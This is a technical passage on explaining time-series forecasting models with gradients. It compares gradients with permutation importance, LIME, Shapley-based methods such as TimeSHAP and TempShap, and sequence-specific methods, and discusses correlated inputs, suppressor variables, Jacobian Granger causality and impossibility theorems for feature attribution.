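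Methods that use the temporal order can also get the lag profile wrong. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) finds that some time-aware methods fail when a series is correlated with its own past, because they can't separate an input's direct effect from its effect through a later input. A plain derivative measures only the direct effect within the model. If a hot morning raises the load at noon, and the forecast depends on the noon load, the derivative with respect to the morning temperature leaves out this indirect effect because it holds the noon load fixed.

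## Correlated inputs and gradients away from the data

A partial derivative measures the effect of changing one reading while the others stay fixed, but neighbouring values in a time series rarely move independently. Suppose hourly temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and each reading depends on the one before it with a correlation of 0.98. Given the 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. readings, the 3 p.m. reading typically differs from its expected value by only about 0.7 degrees.

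Changing only the 3 p.m. reading by a hundredth of a degree still gives a realistic enough input. But the training data contain little variation of this kind, so they barely constrain the model's slope in that direction. If the inputs obey an exact relation, the data don't constrain that slope at all. In that case, even the smallest change to one input alone creates an off-data input, a combination that the process behind the data never or almost never produces.

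### Two models that agree on all real data

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* illustrates the problem with two successive readings, where $x_2$ always equals $d\,x_1$. Two models forecast the next value:

$$\text{A:}\quad y = b\,x_2, \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad y = b\,x_2 + g\,(x_2 - d\,x_1).$$

The bracket in model B is zero for every real input, so the forecasts are identical. The gradients are not.

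| Model | Derivative for $x_1$ | Derivative for $x_2$ | Effect of raising $x_1$ by 1 and $x_2$ by $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0$ | $b$ | $bd$ |
| B | $-gd$ | $b+g$ | $bd$ |

In the paper's numerical test, plain saliency (the size of the gradient) and SmoothGrad both gave $x_1$ a score of 0.25 in model B, and integrated gradients gave it 0.20. These scores are consistent with $g = d = 0.5$ and a standard normal $x_1$. The gradient then has size 0.25, and integrated gradients multiply it by the average size of $x_1$, about 0.8.

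Under the paper's criterion, models that agree on the data must receive the same scores, and an input must score 0 if it is independent of the model's output given the other inputs. Since $x_2$ alone determines the forecast, $x_1$ must score 0.

But the same reasoning applies to $x_2$. The value of $x_1$ determines $x_2$ and therefore the forecast, so $x_2$ must also score 0. Both inputs would then count as irrelevant to a forecast that plainly varies with them. The paper nevertheless draws a link from $x_2$ to the forecast and none from $x_1$. Model A's formula contains only $x_2$, but the formula $bd\,x_1$ gives the same forecasts on all real data, and the first condition forbids treating the two formulas differently.

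Model B is also a counterexample to a remark in the paper's appendix that a non-zero average absolute gradient is sufficient for a direct link between an input and the forecast. The remark holds only if each input can vary in the data while the others stay fixed.

### The argument against gradients

The example supports a more general argument:

1. An explanation of a model should depend only on the model's behaviour on the data.
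2. Gradients also depend on its behaviour elsewhere.
3. Gradients are therefore unfaithful explanations.

The claim about gradients is correct whenever the inputs satisfy an exact relation. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generalize the two-model construction in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If 72 readings came from only 10 underlying quantities, they would satisfy 62 equations, each setting an expression in the readings equal to zero. Adding any of those expressions to the model changes its formula and its gradients but none of its predictions on the data. Only the derivatives along directions in which the data can move stay the same, as in the last column of the table.

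Ordinary training produces such differences too. Suppose a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained on data where the two inputs are always equal and the correct output is $x_1$. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so it brings their sum to 1 and leaves their difference at its random starting value. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.3 end at 0.8 and 0.2, while −0.1 and 0.7 end at 0.1 and 0.9. The two trained models make identical predictions on this data but rank the inputs in opposite orders.

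Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, when only that layer's weights train. If the data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, every update to a weight vector lies in it too, so the part of the vector that points out of the subspace never changes. With half the hidden units active and half the input directions off the data, the off-data part of the gradient has length at least 0.35, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. Smaller starting weights reduce this length, as does a penalty on squared weights, which in the linear example would bring both weights to about 0.5. Their experiments suggest that these effects extend to deeper networks.

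In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used images to measure how much of a real network's gradient points along the data. For one dataset, they generated 1,024-pixel images of digits from only 10 underlying quantities, so they knew exactly in which directions an image could change and remain a plausible digit. They divided the length of the gradient's component in those directions by the length of the whole gradient. For a random vector, this ratio would be about 0.1.

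On all six of their datasets, the raw gradient scored above chance but below SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient times input. High accuracy on new images didn't guarantee a high score, and under ordinary training the score fell as the network fitted its labels more closely. Training on deliberately misleading images raised the score. Participants in a user study found the better-aligned maps more structured, but a map can look structured without accurately describing the model. Better alignment on images doesn't remove the problem in model B, where integrated gradients still give $x_1$ a non-zero score.

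### True to the model or true to the data

To support the claim that explanations should ignore off-data behaviour, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. They then trained it further, penalising it for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, yet the standard Shapley value for sex fell to zero. Gradients have the same weakness, because a model that infers sex from the other inputs without using the entry for sex has a derivative of zero with respect to that entry. A regulator who relied on that zero could approve a model that treats men and women just as differently as before.

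On the other hand, model B does compute with $x_1$. If the sensor for $x_1$ drifts up by one unit, model B's forecast changes by $-gd$ and model A's doesn't change. The gradient predicts this correctly, and an operator would want to know it before the sensor fails.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, put this reply in causal terms. They distinguish a real quantity, such as the temperature outside, from the number fed into the model. The real quantities may depend on one another, but the numbers cause the model's output, and anyone can change one number without changing the others. On this view, running the model on off-data inputs is a legitimate experiment.

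They also show that an explanation that accounts for the correlations can give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always both 0 or both 1, equally often. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Shapley values that fill in missing inputs according to the correlations credit each input with 0.25. If they fill in missing inputs independently, $x_1$ gets the full 0.5.

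In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the two depends on how the explanation will be used. They class the partial derivative as true to the model, and they tested both kinds of Shapley value on two tasks.

In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's characteristics, then set up to ten of them to the average in that order. Predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that ignores correlations. This is almost guaranteed, because for a linear model, a Shapley value that ignores correlations is the coefficient times the characteristic's distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the test sets that characteristic to the average. But real applicants can seldom change one characteristic without affecting others.

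The other task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The ranking that accounts for correlations recovered more of the 40 than the ranking that ignores them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so the ranking that ignores correlations misses the dropped genes. That ranking did about as well as the other when the researchers used an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculation that accounts for correlations took six hours. Someone who wants a gradient ranking to reflect the data can therefore change how they train the model.

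Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, take a middle position, although two of them had written the 2019 paper with Janzing. They still change inputs independently, but average only over combinations in a region around the data, so that erratic model behaviour outside that region doesn't affect the scores. This can't settle the two-model example, because in a thin region around the line $x_2 = d\,x_1$, fixing $x_1$ almost fixes $x_2$, and $x_1$ would again get credit in model A. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two approaches as controversial.

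When two inputs are exactly related by $x_2 = d\,x_1$, the models $b\,x_2$ and $bd\,x_1$ behave identically on the data. A score that depends only on that behaviour has to be the same for both, so it can't identify which input a model uses. Requiring explanations to ignore off-data behaviour therefore rules out asking which input a model uses, which is a reasonable question. Gradients are unfaithful only as answers to a different question.

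That other question is how the forecast changes when an input moves together with its usual companions. Gradients can help to answer it:

$$\tilde s_j = \sum_l s_l\,\beta_{lj},$$

where $s_l$ is the sensitivity to input $l$ and $\beta_{lj}$ is the average change in input $l$ per unit of input $j$ in the data, with $\beta_{jj} = 1$. In both models this gives $bd$ for $x_1$ and $b$ for $x_2$, and equal scores once both inputs are standardised. The tie is appropriate, because either reading contains all the information in the other.

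The guarantee that small squared gradients mean a small share of the output's variance relies on independent inputs, so correlation removes it too. The total Sobol index itself becomes misleading. In models A and B it is zero for both inputs, because neither can vary once the other is fixed, yet together they produce all the variance. *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) warns that applying methods for independent inputs to correlated ones generally gives results that are hard to interpret.

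### Why a high rank is not evidence of a cause

A gradient can describe a model correctly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Suppose an outdoor thermometer reads the air temperature plus some heat from its own electronics, and a second sensor measures only that heat. A good demand model subtracts one from the other:

$$y = 2\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The sensitivities are 2 and −2, so the inputs tie for first place. But the heat of the electronics neither affects electricity demand nor correlates with it.

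Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the target, but including it improves the prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that in a linear model gradient-based scores reduce to the weights, so they necessarily give suppressors credit. The suppressor in the example is at the top of the ranking, so looking only at the top does not solve the problem, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes.

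Janzing and colleagues stress that an input causes the model's output even when, in reality, the predicted quantity causes the input. For example, a model that detects infections may be highly sensitive to body temperature, but lowering a fever doesn't cure the infection that caused it.

### Jacobian Granger causality

Some researchers nonetheless use derivatives to look for influences between time series. They rely on Granger causality, in which series $u$ Granger-causes series $v$ if adding the past of $u$ to the past of $v$ and of the other measured series improves the forecast of $v$.

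Suryadi, Ong and Chew (2022), in *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data*, train a separate feedforward network to predict each series. Each input cell first passes through its own weight, and a penalty on the absolute size of these weights pushes the unneeded ones towards zero. The score for a link at a given lag is the average absolute derivative over the dataset. To decide which links are real, they train three times, discard scores below 1 per cent of the largest, and keep only the top-ranked inputs on which all three runs agree.

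They tested the scores on simulated systems with known links. In the table, the ranking score is the probability that a true link scores higher than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The precision score (the area under the precision-recall curve) falls when false links appear near the top of the ranking.

| Simulated system | Ranking score | Precision score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with 10 series | 0.998 | 0.997 |
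| Lorenz-96, a weather-like system, weakly driven | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Lorenz-96, strongly driven | 0.970 | 0.929 |
| Brain scans | 0.886 | 0.438 |

The method did best of the six on the brain scans and was close to the best on most of the other datasets. It also identified delays well. These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would do in a real application, because the researchers chose each method's penalty strength by its performance against the known links, which nobody would have in practice.

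Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, use one network for all the series and penalise the derivatives themselves during training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{squared forecast error} + \lambda\,\lVert J\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of all outputs with respect to all input cells. For an LSTM on the strongly driven Lorenz-96 system, the penalty raised the ranking score from 0.661 to 0.942. In their usual feedforward network it also reduced the error on new data from 0.109 to 0.083, so the unpenalised network had been fitting noise.

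Results were weaker on more realistic data. On three CausalTime benchmarks, the ranking scores were 0.93 for air quality, 0.73 for traffic and 0.75 for medical records. On five simulated gene networks, they ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, and no competing method did well either. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting caused by the small number of observations.

The penalty makes the derivatives of correlated inputs less arbitrary by discouraging off-data slopes that don't improve accuracy. But it doesn't show which input is the real cause. In the two-model example with $b = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, the derivatives with the smallest sum of squares that still give the right forecasts are 0.4 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that penalises absolute values, which would give 0.5 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Both versions give $x_1$ the larger derivative only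 because it varies over a wider range and so needs a smaller coefficient. The definition of Granger causality doesn't identify the real cause either, since neither input improves a forecast that already uses the other.

Even without exact relations, a causal reading requires several assumptions, including that the measurements are frequent enough. Suryadi and colleagues show that if $x$ drives $z$ continuously, predicting the next $z$ requires the current $x$ as well as the previous one. A network without the current $x$ may estimate it from the causes of $x$, which then look like causes of $z$. Suryadi and colleagues therefore include current values of the other series among the inputs.

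The links must also stay constant over time, unless the network receives time as an input. In a simulation whose links changed at steps 300 and 600, the derivatives showed the changes only when the network had that input.

Finally, the data must include every common cause. In the linear and Lorenz-96 simulations they do, because the measured series make up the whole system, but a grid operator can't be sure its data do. If public holidays reduce both morning traffic and afternoon electricity demand, and the model has traffic data but no calendar, its demand forecast will be sensitive to traffic even though closing a road would not reduce demand.

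## Comparison with permutation, surrogate and Shapley methods

Most alternatives to gradients change the inputs by a noticeable amount, run the model again and compare the results. They need the model's predictions but not its derivatives, which helps when outsiders can't inspect its internals. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) wanted to explain fraud alerts at banks where they might have access only to an interface that returns the model's scores. But these methods usually take far more computation than gradients, and they measure the effect of a large change in the inputs rather than the slope at one point.

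### Occlusion and permutation importance

Occlusion replaces one input cell and measures how much the forecast changes. The replacement can be a fixed value, such as the average. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020) use two versions for time series that draw the replacement at random, one from a uniform distribution and the other from the variable's values in the data. The score shows the effect of using the actual reading instead of the replacement. The demand example takes 72 model runs per forecast for each replacement value.

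Permutation importance gives a global ranking. It swaps an input's values between samples and measures how much the error grows. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, define the score of input $j$ as

$$I_j = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[L\big(y^i, f(x^i_{\text{swapped}})\big) - L\big(y^i, f(x^i)\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y^i$ the true outcome and $x^i_{\text{swapped}}$ the sample with $x_j$ taken from another sample. With 72 input cells and 1,000 samples, one round of swaps takes 72,000 runs.

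If the model is a sum of separate functions $g_j(x_j)$, the inputs are independent and the loss is squared error, the expected permutation score is $2\operatorname{Cov}(y, g_j(x_j))$. An input therefore gets a nonzero score only if its part of the forecast is correlated with the true outcome. For example, if the true relationship is $y = 2x_1$ and the trained model computes $2x_1 + x_2$, with standard normal inputs, the sensitivities are 2 and 1 but the permutation scores are 8 and 0. Permutation correctly shows that $x_2$ adds nothing to accuracy. It doesn't show that removing the $x_2$ term would improve the forecasts, because a swapped value of $x_2$ adds the same expected error as the original.

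### Approximating permutation importance with gradients

Moens, Yu and Salimi-Khorshidi (2020), in *¶ILCRO*, derive a link between the two kinds of ranking. Their version of permutation importance measures the change in the output, not in the loss:

$$P_j = \mathbb E\big[(f(x) - \bar f_j(x))^2\big].$$

Here $\bar f_j(x)$ is the output averaged over the values of $x_j$, with the other inputs fixed. The derivation has three steps:

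1. Expand $f$ around the mean of $x_j$. The first-order term averages to zero, and the second-order term vanishes if the second derivative is zero. So $\bar f_j(x)$ is approximately the output with $x_j$ set to its mean.
2. If $x_j$ is close to its mean, the difference between $f(x)$ and that output is approximately the sensitivity times the distance from the mean.
3. Square this product and average it over the data. If the size of the sensitivity is unrelated to the distance from the mean, the average splits into two factors.

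With $\sigma_j$ for the standard deviation of $x_j$ and $r_j$ for its root-mean-square sensitivity, the result is

$$\sqrt{P_j} \approx \sigma_j\, r_j.$$

For standardised inputs, root-mean-square sensitivity then gives the same ranking as $P_j$. Extending this result to accuracy requires a well-fitted model. If the inputs are independent and the model predicts the correct average outcome for every input, permutation importance measured with squared error equals $2P_j$.

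The approximation can be inaccurate for ReLU networks even though, as Moens and colleagues point out, their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. All their curvature is at the borders between linear pieces. The threshold function $x_1 + 3\max(0, x_2 - 1.5)$ has only one such border, yet the approximation gives 0.60 for $x_2$, while the true $P_2$ is 0.20. The approximation can also change the ranking of the inputs. For a ReLU network that closely fitted $x_1 + 0.2\sin(10x_2)$, squared gradients would rank $x_2$ first, while permutation would rank $x_1$ first, with scores of 2 for $x_1$ and 0.04 for $x_2$. The approximation is safe only if the output is close to linear over the input's whole range.

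### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a single prediction with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original. It samples points around the example, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model that uses only a few of the inputs. The linear model's coefficients are the inputs' scores. Because the model is fitted to the network only in that neighbourhood, the scores depend on how wide the neighbourhood is.

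LIME is closer to gradient methods than it looks. If the points are $x + \varepsilon$, with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, an ordinary regression on many points gives input $j$ the coefficient

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\varepsilon_j f(x+\varepsilon)]}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_j}\right].$$

The equality follows from integration by parts, and the right-hand side is the average that SmoothGrad estimates. With this kind of noise, LIME therefore approximates a smoothed gradient without computing any derivatives. Drawing or weighting the points differently changes the result, as does the penalty that removes weak inputs.

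### The credit-default study

Horel and colleagues compared squared gradients with LIME on a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers. Its 23 features describe each customer and their payment history, and the label records whether they defaulted. The team trained a feedforward network with one hidden layer of 64 units on 25,000 customers and kept 5,000 for testing. Since LIME explains single predictions, they ranked the features globally by counting how often LIME selected each one.

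| Rank | Squared gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latest repayment status | Latest repayment status |
| 2 | Latest payment amount | Credit limit |
| 3 | Credit limit | Latest payment amount |
| 4 | Previous payment amount | Previous payment amount |
| 5 | Repayment status two months earlier | Age |

The gradient and LIME rankings shared four of their top five features. For the 25,000 training samples, computing the gradients took 0.5 seconds and LIME took 6 hours, about 43,000 times as long. The most important features in a small decision tree (latest repayment status, previous payment amount and credit limit) were also near the top of both rankings.

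The speed advantage is clear. The agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because LIME and gradients both measure slopes near the input and could make the same errors. The tree is a more independent check, but it is a different model and might have relied on different features.

Horel and colleagues also used the ranking to discard features. They kept those that made up 90 per cent of the total importance, about 10 of the 23, and trained the original and the reduced network 30 times each. The average test error was 18.66 per cent before selection and 18.47 per cent after it. The reduced network also had half as many hidden units and no penalty on its weights, so the small improvement may not be due to the selection. They did not compare the selected features with ten chosen at random, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped. The network was feedforward, so the paper's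 recurrent formulas remain untested.

### Shapley values and TimeSHAP

A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can change from reference values to actual values. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values. With $m$ inputs, the value for input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

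Shapley values add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output, so they divide that difference among inputs that act together.

Computing them exactly for 72 readings would take $2^{72}$ runs, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. One can instead draw random orders, restore the readings one by one and average the changes, which takes 73 runs per order. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, draws random sets and fits a linear model to the outputs. As Bento and colleagues describe, a set with $k$ actual values gets the weight

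$$\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{k}\,k\,(m-k)}.$$

Sets with almost none or almost all of the actual values have the largest weights because they show the effect of a single input most directly.

TimeSHAP adapts Shapley values to sequences by replacing a whole variable, a whole time step or selected cells. Long sequences have too many possible sets of inputs, so the method first combines old events that hardly matter. It splits the sequence into an early and a late part, computes both parts' exact Shapley values from four runs of the model, and moves the split back in time until the early part's value falls below a tolerance. It then treats the early part as one input.

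Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a gated recurrent unit network, a simpler relative of the LSTM, that detects criminals taking over bank accounts. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median sequence length fell from about 139 events to 14. Over ten repeated calculations with up to 32,000 sampled sets, the standard deviation of the values fell from 1.71 times their mean to 0.98 times. This is still a lot of noise, whereas a gradient gives the same ranking every time it is calculated.

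In one alert with a score of 0.84, the current transaction contributed only 0.001. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and further transactions followed that change, a pattern fraud analysts know well. Across all alerts, the latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the score on average. The customer's age also contributed noticeably, and a later audit found more false alarms among older customers.

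### Where the methods agree and where they part

For a linear model with independent, standardised inputs, all these methods produce the same global ranking. If input $j$ has coefficient $w_j$ and the reference values are zero, its root-mean-square score is $|w_j|$ for gradients, unpenalised LIME, occlusion and Shapley values. If the model is also correct, the input's permutation importance is $2w_j^2$, which gives the same order.

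Local rankings can differ even then, as the first row of the table shows. Each cell gives the scores of $u$ and $v$. The reference values are zero, and LIME uses normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Function and input | Gradient | LIME | Occlusion | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $2u + v$ at $u=1$, $v=3$ | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Saturated: $1-\max(0,1-u-v)$ at $u=v=1$ | 0, 0 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
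| Threshold: $u + 3\max(0, v-1.5)$ at $u=1$, $v=1.6$ | 1, 3 | 1, 1.74 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0.3 |
| Interaction: $uv$ at $u=3$, $v=1$ | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Just above the threshold, gradients and LIME rank $v$ first because the output rises steeply with $v$ there. The other two methods rank $u$ first because $v$ has added only 0.3 to the output at that point. At $v = 1.4$, the gradient for $v$ would be 0, but LIME's coefficient would be 1.26 because some of the points it samples lie above the threshold.

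Only Shapley values give any substantial credit in the saturated case. For the product, occlusion credits each input with the full output of 3, so the credits sum to 6, twice the output. If $v$ is 0 instead of 1, both occlusion and Shapley values give zero to both inputs, because the output equals the reference output. The gradient with respect to $v$ is still 3, which an operator would want to know if $v$ could change.

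### Methods made for sequences

Swapping one hourly temperature between samples barely reduces a model's accuracy if the readings before and after it contain nearly the same information, so all 24 readings in a day might look unimportant when tested one at a time. Sood and Craven's method, TIME, therefore swaps a variable's whole series first. If the error grows significantly, TIME uses a binary search to find the longest stretches at the start and end of the series that it can swap without raising the error much, and treats the rest as the important window. It then shuffles the time steps within that window to test whether the model depends on their order, which a ranking of sensitivities doesn't show.

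On simulated data with 10 variables and 20 steps, TIME took 371 seconds per model, while permuting every cell separately took 1,478 seconds. TIME assumes that each variable has only one important window and that all sequences have the same length.

Sood and Craven applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts deaths in intensive care from 76 variables over 48 hours. TIME identified 31 important variables, almost always with windows near the end of the 48 hours. An LSTM retrained on these windows alone ranked patients by risk almost as well as the original, scoring 0.836 against 0.838 (guessing would give 0.5). As a control, twenty models with randomly chosen variables and windows averaged 0.801. The credit-default study has no such control. The late windows can't be an artefact of fading gradients, since TIME doesn't use gradients. They may reflect what happens before a patient dies, as Sood and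 Craven suggest, or the LSTM may never have learned to use the early hours.

FIT, the method of Tonekaboni and colleagues, is for models that update a probability at every step. It measures how much of the latest update a new reading explains:

$$D(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - D(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{S}).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The prediction is $p_{t-1}$ before the update and $p_t$ after it. The prediction $p_t^S$ is the one made when the model receives the new reading being scored and a second model, the generator, supplies plausible values for the other new readings. Suppose a patient's risk of death rises from 10 to 40 per cent, and the new blood pressure alone would have raised it to 35. The divergence of $p_t$ from $p_{t-1}$ is 0.311 and from $p_t^S$ only 0.005, so blood pressure explains nearly all of the update.

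FIT compares predictions only at the step when a reading arrives, so it misses delayed effects. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, using a label that changed two steps after a spike in the input. FIT and occlusion failed almost completely, while gradient-based methods did about as well as they had without the delay.

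Their own method, WinIT, scores a reading by its effect on the next several predictions. Let $i(a,b)$ be the change in the prediction at step $b$ when a generator replaces all of a variable's readings from step $a$ to step $b$. The importance of the reading at step $a$ is then

$$i(a,b) - i(a+1,b),$$

averaged over the steps $b$ in a window. The subtraction leaves what the reading adds to the later readings of the same variable. A temperature that simply repeats in the next hour scores close to zero, although the model may be very sensitive to it.

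Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, search for a small set of cells that is enough to preserve the prediction. Their method, Dynamask, gives each cell a number $m$ between 0 and 1 and replaces its value $x$ with

$$m\,x + (1-m)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ can be the variable's average over neighbouring steps. Back-propagation through the model adjusts the numbers so that the prediction changes as little as possible while only a chosen fraction of the cells has values near 1. Dynamask therefore needs derivatives, and it runs a new optimisation for every prediction. The moving average also creates a blind spot. If a temperature stays constant all day, replacing it with its average changes nothing, so nothing in the search favours keeping it, even if the forecast depends heavily on its level.

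| Method | What the score measures | What it needs | Runs for one forecast from 72 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Reaction to a small change | Derivatives | One forward and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | Change in output when a reading is replaced | Predictions | 72 per replacement value |
| Permutation | Rise in error when samples swap a reading | Predictions, true outcomes | 72 per swap, for every sample |
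| LIME | Slope of a linear imitation | Predictions | One per sampled point |
| Shapley values | Share of the difference from a reference output | Predictions, reference values | 73 per sampled order |
| TIME | Rise in error when samples swap a window | Predictions, true outcomes | Works only on whole datasets |
| FIT | Part of the latest update that a reading explains | A prediction at every step, a generator | 72 per draw from the generator |
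| WinIT | Effect on the next few predictions | A prediction at every step, a generator | 585 per draw with a ten-step window |
| Dynamask | Whether preserving the prediction requires the reading | Derivatives | Many forward and backward passes |

### Shapley values for forecasting

Forecasters usually predict several steps ahead, and an input may matter for the next hour but not for tomorrow. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) computes a Shapley value for every combination of input cell and forecast step. The values divide up the reduction in squared error instead of the output, so they can be computed only once the true outcomes are known.

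Their program draws random orders in pairs, each with its reverse. A weather dataset with 14 variables and 24 hours has 336 cells, so one order takes 337 model runs, and the 32 pairs (64 orders) used for the main results take 21,568. These runs cover all 24 forecast steps at once, while gradients for the same steps need 24 backward passes.

For a linear forecaster, computing Shapley values adds nothing to the local ranking. When the Shapley values divide up the output, each $\phi_j$ is the sensitivity times the input's distance from its reference value, $s_j(x_j - b_j)$, and the estimates of Zhao and colleagues matched this on three real datasets. When they divide up the squared error instead, every $\phi_j$ for a forecast is multiplied by the same factor, which is the sum of two errors, one with all inputs at their reference values and one with all inputs at their actual values. The ranking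 by magnitude stays the same for each forecast, but an average over many forecasts gives more weight to those with a large factor.

Shapley values have a clearer advantage when inputs duplicate each other. Zhao and colleagues gave a model two noisy copies of the signal that determined the target, with a correlation of 0.98. Removing one copy at a time (leave-one-out) credited the pair with half of its joint value, because the model could still use the other copy. Shapley values credited it with 104 per cent, which is correct within estimation error. At a correlation of 0.20, the two methods gave similar results. On real data, deleting cells in Shapley order also worsened forecasts faster than deleting them in leave-one-out order, but this advantage did not persist when the test replaced the deleted cells with values predicted from the remaining inputs.

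The LSTMs in these experiments relied on all 24 input steps (hours in two of the datasets, days in the third), with only a slight preference for recent ones. With steps numbered from 0 (the oldest) to 23, the importance-weighted average position ranged from 12.5 to 14.3, compared with 11.5 if all steps were equally important. So the influence of early inputs does not necessarily fade over sequences this short. However, noise in the estimates may make the importance profiles look flatter than they are, because Zhao and colleagues average absolute values.

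GroupSegment-SHAP, which Kim and Park proposed in 2026, instead groups related variables over stretches of time. This takes far fewer model runs, but the grouping was slow in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. It made the method the slowest of the six, at 64 seconds against 0.5 for TempShap.

### The impossibility theorems

People often use contributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can fail completely. Its main theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average reference output. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values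 have both properties.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and some reference values lie outside the range of interest.
- The possible models are varied enough that any behaviour within that range can continue outside it as a function with two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

For any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, no rule that uses only the contributions is guaranteed to distinguish them better than a coin toss.

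The proof builds models that behave differently near the input but receive the same contribution. With one input, a value of $x = 1$ and a reference of 0, the following two models are enough:

$$\text{A:}\quad f(x) = x, \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad f(x) = \min(3x,\; 2-x).$$

A and B both output 0 at the reference and 1 at $x = 1$, so every complete method assigns $x$ a contribution of 1. But their derivatives at $x = 1$ are 1 and −1, so raising $x$ slightly increases the output of A and lowers the output of B.

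The theorem describes the worst case, so a method could still work for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also drew models at random from a simple family, $ax^n - x$, and proved that under mild conditions the contribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) dismisses the theorem as the unsurprising result that linear explanations can't capture complex models, although model B has only two linear pieces. The paper proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and recommends scoring such inputs as a group.

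Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough $\delta$, the gradient is always enough to distinguish a model whose output moves by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ from one whose output moves by more than $\delta\varepsilon$ when the input moves by up to $\delta$. This result needs a limit on curvature, because $y = 0$ and $y = Mx^2$ have the same derivative at zero, however large $M$ is. Their statement omits the limit and uses one value of $\delta$ for all differentiable models. If the second derivative never exceeds $K$ in size, the guarantee holds for $\delta$ up to $\varepsilon/(2K)$. For larger input changes, gradients can be as misleading as contributions.

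The team also tested trained non-sequential networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether each method predicted which way the output would move, or whether it would move much at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

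Part of the failure comes from the test for direction, which treats a large positive contribution as evidence that raising the input will raise the output. But even for a linear model, the contribution is $w_j(x_j - b_j)$, which has the wrong sign whenever the input is below its reference value. This happens about half the time when the reference is the average. It would explain why integrated gradients did better when the reference was each input's minimum. Dividing each contribution by $x_j - b_j$ would remove this error, but not the one in models A and B.

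Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding what one wants to know and running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output's slope never exceeds 1, and an operator wants to know whether moving one input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect 92 per cent of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and for ten inputs a similar detection rate takes about 20,000 runs.

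## Tests of whether gradient rankings are correct

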